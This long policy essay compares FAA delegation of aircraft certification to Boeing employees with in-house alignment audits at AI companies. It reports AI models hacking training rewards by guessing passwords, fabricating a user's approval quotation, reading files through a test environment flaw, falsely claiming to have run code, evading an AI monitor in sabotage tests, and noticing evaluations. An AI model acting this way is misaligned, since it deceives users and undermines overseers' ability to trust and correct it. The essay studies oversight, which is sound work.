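The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* summarizes the ban as covering undue pressure and the assignment of work unrelated to certification. The ban's text is narrower. It seems to leave out polite pressure, like the daily question from Joan's manager, and it covers other work only if that work conflicts with the unit member's duties for the FAA. The definition Boeing itself drafted after its 2016 survey would have covered more.

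A unit member must report interference to an office in her own company, which investigates and tells the FAA what it found and how it responded. This should give the FAA a record of complaints that it lacked in 2016. But the employer writes that record, and Boeing's 2016 survey found that some unit members worried about reporting pressure. A unit member could contact the FAA directly, and her company could not forbid it, but the Act makes the company's office the normal route.

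An engineer who speaks up also has some protection. Aircraft makers, their contractors and their suppliers may not dismiss or penalize an employee for giving the company or the government information about an actual or alleged violation of aviation safety rules. This clearly protects an engineer who reports falsified test data, but it gives weaker protection to one who thinks a lawful design is dangerous, because she may have no violation to allege. Anyone at Boeing who had doubts about MCAS was roughly in that position, if the inquiries were right to find that the company had followed the rules.

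### Who pays the unit member

The Act leaves the unit members' employment arrangement as it was, and in one respect makes it more secure by requiring each new member to be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company, or an employee of one of its suppliers. When Congress amended this part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* in 2024, it kept the employment rule and extended the funding and the FAA's briefings to Congress until 2028.

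The company can therefore still set a unit member's salary and decide whether to promote her or lay her off. It may not use these powers to punish her for a decision, but she would have to show that it had. This would be hard, because supervisors rarely write down why they gave someone a mediocre raise after a difficult year.

The Act mostly limits how an employer may use its power over the employees who check its work, but does not remove that power. Congress had practical reasons for leaving it in place, since the FAA could not have hired enough replacements for those employees quickly, and many of the replacements would presumably have come from Boeing.

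### Penalties for pressure

Four months before the Act passed, the FAA accused Boeing of interfering with unit members at its 787 plant in South Carolina. *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees* (Werfelman, 2020) describes two proposed penalties totaling $1.25 million. In the larger case, for $1.07 million, the agency alleged that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved ODA structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that Boeing had pressured or interfered with unit members from September 2018 to May 2019. The smaller case concerned the inspection of a single 787-9 on February 26, 2020.

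The timing reflects poorly on Boeing. The company had been working on a better definition of undue pressure since its 2016 survey, and the 787-9 inspection took place almost a year after the second MAX crash. But the FAA said that the unit members had done their job properly despite the pressure, and that the aircraft were safe to fly when they got their certificates.

Boeing settled both cases in February 2021 for $1.21 million. At the same time, it paid $5.4 million for failing to keep its promises under the settlement that took effect in 2016. That settlement allowed for up to $24 million, and in the Act, Congress had just urged the FAA to collect everything Boeing owed under it.

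In December 2021, Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published the accounts of seven whistleblowers from the FAA and the industry. The whistleblowers described pressure on engineers and an agency that had lost much of its ability to oversee manufacturers. Seven accounts from people who chose to come forward aren't enough to establish how common these problems were. They also provide little evidence about the reforms, because the FAA did not have to start approving unit members until January 2022.

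In a more informative case, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties in September 2025 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, most of which concerned production quality. But it also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. Congress had banned this crude kind of pressure more than two and a half years before the alleged incident.

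One allegation doesn't prove that the ban has failed. The FAA found out about the incident, which it might not have done in 2016, and the unit member was willing to call the aircraft non-compliant. But the agency announced the $3.1 million penalty against the company, which takes in that much in less than half an hour. Fines probably have to be imposed on supervisors themselves to change how they behave the week before a delivery, and the Act lets the FAA fine them.

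### The expert panel

Congress also ordered a review of how well Boeing's ODA was working. The Act called for a panel of 24 people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other companies with ODAs, along with a lawyer and two independent engineers. The panel could vote by majority to enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. A finding needed the support of ten members and a recommendation needed 18, and dissenters could attach their own views. The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days, but took about two years to appoint it.

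The panel reported in February 2024, making 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its members had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted more than 250 interviews, drawn on seven surveys, and met employees at six Boeing sites. They found that there was a disconnect on safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company, and that some employees doubted they could report a problem without retaliation.

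Boeing had reorganized the management of its ODA unit, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and made the members' independence clearer to the rest of the company. But it found that managers could still retaliate, especially through salaries and furlough rankings (the order in which the company would lay people off).

The report is the best available evidence about the part of the system that Congress left alone. The members had far better access than a journalist or an academic would get, and some worked for companies with ODAs, so they were not hostile to delegation. However, they identified opportunities for managers to retaliate but did not count how often managers had done so. They were also studying Boeing's culture and structure, so the report can't settle whether unit members had approved anything unsafe.

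The Act let the FAA limit, suspend or end Boeing's ODA after reading the findings. Instead, the agency gave the company 90 days to produce an improvement plan. In 2022, it had renewed the ODA for three years rather than the five Boeing wanted. It renewed the ODA for another three years in May 2025, according to its announcement of the next step in returning Boeing's powers (FAA, 2025).

### The door plug

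On January 5, 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. A door plug fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit.

This was a production failure, not a design failure. Mechanics at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair the fuselage, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The National Transportation Safety Board found that nobody had put the bolts back, although Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) describes them as incorrectly reinstalled. The board also found gaps in Boeing's quality assurance, and ineffective FAA oversight of how the company removed and reinstalled parts.

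The accident is weak evidence against delegation, because FAA inspectors were issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates at the time. It is better evidence that a final inspection can't make up for poor control of earlier work. Boeing had no record that anyone had opened the plug. By the end of production, a cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been, so a more independent inspector would not have seen that they were missing.

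After the accident the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a review his office had started before the blowout. Its full title describes those processes as "Not Effective". According to Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production*, the auditors found that the FAA had no effective system for overseeing individual factories and that its audits were not comprehensive enough to catch important defects. They also found that the agency had not dealt with long-known weaknesses in how Boeing supervised its suppliers.

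The inspector general was criticizing the FAA's own work here, not the unit members'. This matters because the FAA then used its own inspectors as the standard for judging Boeing's.

### Testing Boeing against the FAA

The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates approve finished aircraft rather than designs. On September 29, 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them for some aircraft in alternate weeks. It had proposed the penalty over the pressured unit member 17 days earlier.

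Having the FAA and Boeing inspect aircraft in alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a delegate. The same factories build the aircraft in both weeks, so if Boeing's unit members are as careful as the FAA's inspectors, the two groups should find about the same number of problems. If Boeing's unit members find far fewer, they are probably missing something, and the FAA can learn this without delegating all the inspections. The test measures what company employees find, so it avoids the argument about whether they can be independent.

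Based on eight months of data, the FAA judged the findings comparable and returned the full authority on July 20, 2026. The FAA published no figures with its announcement, so outsiders can't tell how close the results were or how many aircraft the test covered.

Even with good figures, a comparison like this works much better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose that each side checks 200 aircraft, and that one aircraft in 500 has a serious defect which FAA inspectors always catch and Boeing's unit members always miss. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that the FAA's 200 include no such aircraft is

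(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about two times in three, both sides would report no serious defects, even though one of them was incapable of finding any. The test can show that Boeing's people notice ordinary faults, but little about whether they would notice one that could bring down an aircraft.

Boeing's unit members also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and Boeing badly wanted them to do well. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) calls improving quality and regaining regulators' trust crucial to Boeing's ability to raise production. Boeing's commercial interest therefore favored careful inspection during those eight months. It may not do so once the comparison has ended and a late aircraft simply costs money. A more demanding test would have both sides inspect the same aircraft without seeing each other's results. The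 FAA could still do this for a random sample.

The comparison with FAA inspectors is reassuring only if those inspectors are good at finding the problems that matter, and they had passed the aircraft that later lost a door plug in flight.

That point also supports the FAA's main reason for the decision, that its inspectors can do more good earlier in production. In 2025 the agency said that returning some certificates to Boeing would let more inspectors watch critical assembly stages, look for trends, and check that employees could report problems without fear. This is a good argument, because an inspector who sees mechanics open a door plug can ask about the bolts, which are out of sight by the time the certificate is signed weeks later.

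But the argument depends on the FAA having enough inspectors and sending them to the factories. In March 2026 the department's deputy inspector general, Behm (2026), told a House hearing that the FAA was short of inspectors. According to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026), he said the agency struggled to complete all its required inspections and sometimes conducted them virtually when an inspector would normally have to be on site. He was describing the whole agency rather than its Boeing office, but an agency short of inspectors will be tempted to use the freed time elsewhere.

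Some of the public criticism has been less precise. The headline of Werner (2026), *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*, leaves out the FAA's continuing inspections and its power to take back the delegated authority. The agency's description of Boeing's ODA as "an independent group within the company" deserves criticism more, because it is hard to reconcile with what the expert panel found about salaries and furlough rankings.

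### Since July 2026

On November 2, 2026, the FAA ordered inspections of 60 American-registered 787s. *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, 2026) explains that Boeing had no documents confirming that anyone had done the required checks on sealant inside a fuel tank. Bad sealant there could let a lightning strike ignite the fuel. The order concerns how Boeing built the aircraft, and the FAA confirmed that the checks now take place during production, so the order is not evidence that the July decision was wrong. This is another defect that an inspector could hardly have found by looking at a finished aircraft, although a missing record is easier to notice than a missing bolt.

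Later that month the inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers. Focal News reports that the office cited the door-plug accident and its own 2024 finding that FAA inspectors had not made sure suppliers checked the first examples of new parts. It had last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008. The FAA said it would cooperate fully. Boeing has appointed Doug Ackerman to review its certification processes while the 737-10 and 777-9 await approval, according to Airways Magazine's *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

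The production cap had risen to 47 MAX aircraft a month by the summer, but Boeing has struggled to build more than 42 and says it won't rush. Because of the slower schedule, it plans to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5 percent of its commercial workforce, through attrition and layoffs, and to give layoff notices in December. Australian Aviation's *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe* (2026) reports that, according to the engineers' union, Boeing has refused to rule out deeper cuts. Some unit members will be deciding whether an aircraft is fit to deliver while their employer decides whom to keep, which is the situation the expert panel worried about, although there is no sign that Boeing will use the layoffs against them.

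## How AI companies audit the alignment of their own models

Unlike Joan, who judges her fuel pump against a government rule, Martin works mostly with tests and thresholds that his own employer chose. AI companies now publish a great deal about those tests, far more than Boeing published about MCAS before the crashes. They publish much less about who can stop a release based on the results.

### How the practice grew

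When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card. It had also let an outside group, the forerunner of the testing organization METR, check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and the group found that it could not. That September, Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangers the company would test for and the precautions it would take. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

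These documents dealt mainly with misuse, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Whether the model itself might lie or evade control got less attention until May 2025, when Anthropic included a long alignment audit in its system card for Claude Opus 4. That October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed all the models the company had deployed and concluded that the risk of their misaligned behavior contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

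All this was voluntary, and the companies decided for themselves when it applied. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be open about its risk assessments. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had called the card "forthcoming" on April 2 and still hadn't published it a week later. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert told Fortune that it was meager. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

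### One audit, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, together with Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both is more than 200 pages long, and about 50 of those pages cover the alignment audit.

Anthropic gives no start date for the audit, but its staff tested the model continuously during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They examined several snapshots (copies saved during training), but most of the published results come from the final one, the version customers received. Focusing on the released version is good practice because further training can change how a model behaves.

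Because the auditors started early, they could also look at how the company was training the model. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns a reward for success. Staff noticed that some practice tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and that the model could earn rewards by guessing one. When they recreated the situation in a separate test, every Claude model in production searched for credentials every time.

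Anthropic then checked all the practice environments of this kind and found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed those environments from future training runs, but too late for Mythos 5.1, which still cheated about 15 percent of the time on new computer tasks. Anthropic had tested the environments before using them, but with older models that were too weak to find the tricks, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods.

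In the largest part of the audit, AI models ran the tests and scored the results. An investigator model ran Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios mostly written by hand. The investigator could play the user, invent tools and their results, or rewind a conversation and try something else. A separate judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behavior, such as deceiving users or helping with fraud. The judge was Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, which also served as an investigator, along with a variant of itself. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and better than Mythos 5.

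The audit generated tens of thousands of transcripts and human experts read only hundreds of them, so some automation is unavoidable. But a judge from the same model family may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, much as the FAA and Boeing shared the four-second assumption about pilots. Anthropic tested for favoritism, though an impartial judge could still miss problems. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts only about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them, and Mythos 5, the actual judge, showed no clear bias.

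Staff also monitored the model while Anthropic's own employees used it. The model worked around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. In one case, it needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, so it supplied a quotation the user had never written.

Anthropic acknowledges that the audit's evidence is somewhat weaker than it was for Mythos 5, because employees had used the newer model less. It also lists gaps in the automated sessions, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, and languages other than English. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and calls this check "lightweight".

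In one of thousands of trials, the model exploited a flaw in an outside partner's test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic's tests had missed this behavior, but the partner caught it, searched its records, and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test. It also acknowledges that outsiders, not its own evaluations, caught this and the more serious incidents it disclosed in 2026.

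One finding is almost identical to Martin's. A user asked the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game, in a session where the model could not run code. It replied that one version had won decisively "in my runs". A tool that Anthropic's researchers use to translate the model's internal activity into rough English indicated that the model "never actually ran it". The session involved an early snapshot of the model. In the automated sessions, the finished model made false claims of having completed tasks less often than its predecessors did. Anthropic did not consider the behavior a sign of significant misalignment.

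The auditors also measured how well the model could hide misconduct. They told it to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary software work while another AI model monitored it for suspicious behavior. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13 percent with it. Both rates were higher than for any model Anthropic had previously released. Because the model was following instructions, the test does not show whether it would try to deceive anyone on its own. The results do make a clean audit somewhat less reassuring, because auditors are more likely to miss misconduct when a model is better at hiding it.

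### Reviewing the audit and deciding on release

The card's title page names only the company. Before publishing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of its internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. The model described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid", but noted that staff had grouped the file-reading incident with two other observations of worrying behavior, which the draft did not describe individually.

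Anthropic published this criticism and replied that it could not describe the two observations without a third party's approval, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported. An outside reader can't check that. Still, comparing a public draft with what employees say privately to each other is a good idea, and a similar comparison at Boeing might have found the ten-second simulator result. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose it and wrote its instructions, which weakens the review.

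Anthropic writes that outside testers contribute to its "launch decision-making". Neither the card's introduction nor its summary of the alignment findings names the person or committee who approved the release, whereas for aircraft it is clear who has the authority to sign.

The choice of thresholds matters as much as the choice of decision-maker. In the September card, one sign of danger is that AI has at least doubled the pace of Anthropic's own AI research for a sustained period. The company saw no such doubling. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced the next version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in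 *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he thinks most of the company's risk decisions are good. Either answer is arguable when the estimate is so close to the threshold, and Anthropic both set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it.

The November card also discloses a problem without making clear how much it matters. In 43 percent of the automated audit's transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced a real choice. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse. The complaint seems fair, because if taking a situation for a test makes a model behave better, the audit will understate the risk in ordinary use.

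### How the three companies compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to disclose in their public documents whom their auditors report to. Outsiders can't tell who manages an auditor, sets her pay or ranks her in a layoff, the powers that worried the expert panel on Boeing. Anthropic does disclose a partial separation between writing and checking. Four people wrote its 2025 sabotage report, and two others, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed it internally. Anthropic also says in an April 2026 risk report that an internal Stress-Testing Team can read the passages withheld from the public and comment on whether withholding them was appropriate. Boeing suggested a similar separation for its unit members after its 2016 survey.

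No published rule seems to give an individual auditor the power to delay a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive or his designee, who makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gave comparable decisions to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind has referred such decisions to its internal governance bodies. An auditor with a serious finding may well cause a delay under any of these arrangements, but only by persuading someone more senior.

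The companies can also rewrite these rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, less than three years after the first version, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version in two years. Frequent revision makes sense in a field that changes this fast, but no regulator has to approve these policies. Boeing, by contrast, needs the FAA's approval for its ODA manual and for all but minor changes to it.

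Anthropic describes three ways for employees to report safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises confidentiality so that people can speak without fear of retaliation. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that also offers an anonymous route. Google DeepMind's framework seems to have no dissent procedure of its own, so its auditors presumably use Google's general channels. Anthropic's anonymous channel has a limit that aviation engineers would recognize. It is for policy violations, so it may not cover an employee who believes a model is dangerous even though the company has followed its policy.

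As far as the public record shows, Anthropic gives outside reviewers the most access. It gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought the report presented its evidence mostly clearly but wanted more analysis in places. When METR later reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report, it reused evidence from its previous review. That evidence included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

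Outsiders have much less to work with before a release. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran a few of its own tests, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, which included 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called the result "preliminary" and said it had not tried to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR was also studying whether the model could automate AI research, not whether it was honest. A reader who sees METR's name in the card could easily mistake this work for an independent alignment audit.

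OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use outside testers. METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which lets the company decide when it is appropriate. At all three companies, outside access before a release depends largely on the company's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can request an outside review of its risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and should at least do so next time.

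All three publish some unflattering findings, which companies seldom volunteer. In that August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this lapse.

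OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Six days later it expanded the card's description of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training. OpenAI deserves credit for making the correction easy to find in the change log, but anyone who read the card before then saw a less cautious version. In its separate public summary, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

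Google divides its findings between model cards and longer reports on severe risks. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind provides what it considers essential information and warns that this information may change. In its longer report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company describes its estimates of harm as highly uncertain and based partly on its own experts' judgment. This admission about its method is useful but less specific than Anthropic's account of what its model did wrong.

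### What the law requires

The most directly relevant US law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the most powerful models must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same figure Congress set for aircraft makers that hide safety-critical information.

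The Act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally include Martin. His employer may not punish him for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or his own managers about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If he can show that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on what the company has done in response.

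But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that invents test results would probably not meet that threshold, so Martin would be protected only if he could connect his finding to something much worse or to a broken rule.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. As amended in 2026, it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator either. The state's general labor law already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public safety. For someone in Martin's position, the labor law may be more useful than California's law because it doesn't require a violation or a catastrophe.

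The European Union goes furthest on outside evaluation. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, describes one way to comply. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each new model and to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

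The US appears to have no general equivalent at the federal level. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order that required developers to give the government their safety test results, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A federal center tests models before release, but under voluntary agreements. Federal securities law can protect an employee who reports that a company has misled its investors, but this covers a false claim about safety only if the claim would matter to investors.

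None of these laws delegates a public function to an AI company's employees. A regulator can punish a company for a false statement about an audit, but the company can release the model without the regulator accepting the audit. The AI Act comes closest to delegation by letting the European Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts must be independent of every AI provider, so Martin could not be one of them.

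## Whether in-house AI auditors face the same pressures

Of the pressures investigators documented at Boeing, deadlines have the clearest counterpart at AI companies, because OpenAI's own staff have admitted to one case. The evidence for the others varies a lot. Some comes from documents the companies published about their own mistakes, which are fairly trustworthy when unflattering. Some comes from named former employees, and much of the rest comes from anonymous sources, who may know a great deal but whom outsiders can't question.

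Few of these people have Martin's job. Several of the best-known critics trained models or did long-term research, so they can describe a company's mood better than its audits. The reporting also doesn't measure how common pressure is, which Boeing tried to do in its 2016 survey of unit members.

### Deadlines

The leaders of the 737 MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. OpenAI's employees also worked to a deadline. They had to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks before the May 2024 launch date that the company's leaders had set for its GPT-4o model. Testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from staff, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the events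 anonymously.

A representative of the testing team, also anonymous, defended OpenAI but confirmed much of the story. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had afterwards agreed not to work that way again. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

Because both sides agree about the week, this is good evidence of pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure did any harm. Employees had expected the model to pass. The representative had also agreed with the company's leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested, whereas Boeing had no earlier MAX to deliver instead.

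A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months for GPT-4 with days for a newer model, o3, and reports that people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester in its headline. These articles and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) are all based on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate each other.

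Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. The reply deserves some weight, because a computer can now do in one night testing that might have taken people weeks in 2023. But automation speeds up running tests more than it speeds up interpreting strange results.

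The pace has not eased since. In a July 2026 memo seen by WIRED, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". A memo by a senior manager is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but Chen was also justifying a reorganization. He did not write that anyone had cut a test short. Outside testers seem to work on the same short schedules. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which was enough only for what it called a preliminary result.

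Companies have also accepted delays for safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its practice environments for about a month, and that summer it paused some riskier training for several weeks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson on delays to a recent model for security reasons, and reports OpenAI's statement that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

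These delays hurt a company in a close race, but most of them came during training, before customers had a launch date to look forward to. A delay in the last week before a publicly announced launch would be a harder test.

### Building the model and judging it

At Boeing, some senior engineers developed a way to show compliance and then approved it themselves. At OpenAI, this kind of dual role is clearest in senior leadership. In the July 2026 reorganization, Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment and is now vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the arrangement familiar.

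OpenAI has a reasonable case for the change. Auditors who work closely with the people training a model can find problems while there is still time to fix them, as Anthropic's staff did when they noticed that practice tasks were rewarding the model for guessing passwords. A separate safety department might learn of such problems only when the model was finished. But when a test result threatens a release, the executive who has to take the testers' side is also responsible for the research that produced the model. The memo is solid evidence of who reports to whom, but nobody has shown that the change has altered an auditor's judgment.

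Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. During its April freeze, it asked the staff who had built its practice environments to test and fix their own work. Every repaired environment then had to be re-certified before Anthropic used it in training again. This sensible arrangement resembles the distinction in aircraft certification between showing compliance and finding it, but Anthropic does not say whether the certifiers were independent of the builders.

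### Shares, pay and careers

The expert panel that examined Boeing's ODA worried about salaries and furlough rankings. At the leading AI companies, the more obvious worry is shares. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion when the company went public in November 2026. The average is

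$232 billion / 5,300 ≈ $43.8 million

Holdings vary widely, and someone who joined last year may have only a small fraction of this average. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An employee with the average holding who did so would still have about $39.4 million in shares. If the price then fell by 1 percent, they would lose about $394,000, which is probably more than Joan earns in two years.

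Auditors who hold shares may still object to a release. A disaster caused by a model would lower the share price far more than a month's delay would, and an employee who is already rich can afford to resign. Most findings in an alignment audit are borderline, and the shares probably matter most for these, because the cost of a delay is certain and the harm from going ahead is only possible.

*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company now faces pressure from shareholders to make profits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the pull between safety and progress as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He said that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing to go at 90 and use the difference to build the model properly. He made this promise about the company's pace when shareholders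 had owned publicly traded stock for less than a day.

Career worries are harder to document. The three people who described the GPT-4o tests asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, as some of Boeing's unit members had. None of the three described any actual retaliation.

Many safety staff have left AI companies, especially OpenAI. Gizmodo traces the departures to Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control more powerful future AI and resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, said he had seen a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that several more people left in the summer of 2026, including Heidecke and OpenAI's head of ethics. Barrett's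 *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reports public departures from both OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026.

Leike and Saunders made specific criticisms under their own names, so they are better witnesses than the anonymous sources, but neither was describing an audit he had run. A list of departures is weaker evidence by itself, since AI researchers change jobs often and for many reasons. Miles Brundage, who is also on Gizmodo's list, is now the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. His case for outside audits draws on his experience inside a company, and perhaps on some disappointment too.

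The turnover could weaken audits even if nobody left in protest, because it removes auditors who have seen three models go wrong in the same way and would recognize the problem in a fourth. Boeing's long-serving engineers could at least remember what the simulator had shown in 2012, but that did not help much.

### Concerns that colleagues explained away

At Boeing, colleagues reassured the unit member who had raised concerns about MCAS. The best evidence of something similar at an AI company is Anthropic's own account from August 2026. Automated monitors had flagged some practice environments as possibly defective, for instance because a model could earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

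Outsiders know this only because Anthropic published it, and since the admission is embarrassing, there is little reason to doubt it. The reviewers' mistake is understandable, because automated monitors raise many false alarms and a reviewer who dismisses one is usually right. The Boeing engineer who gave a reassuring answer was presumably right about most things too. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

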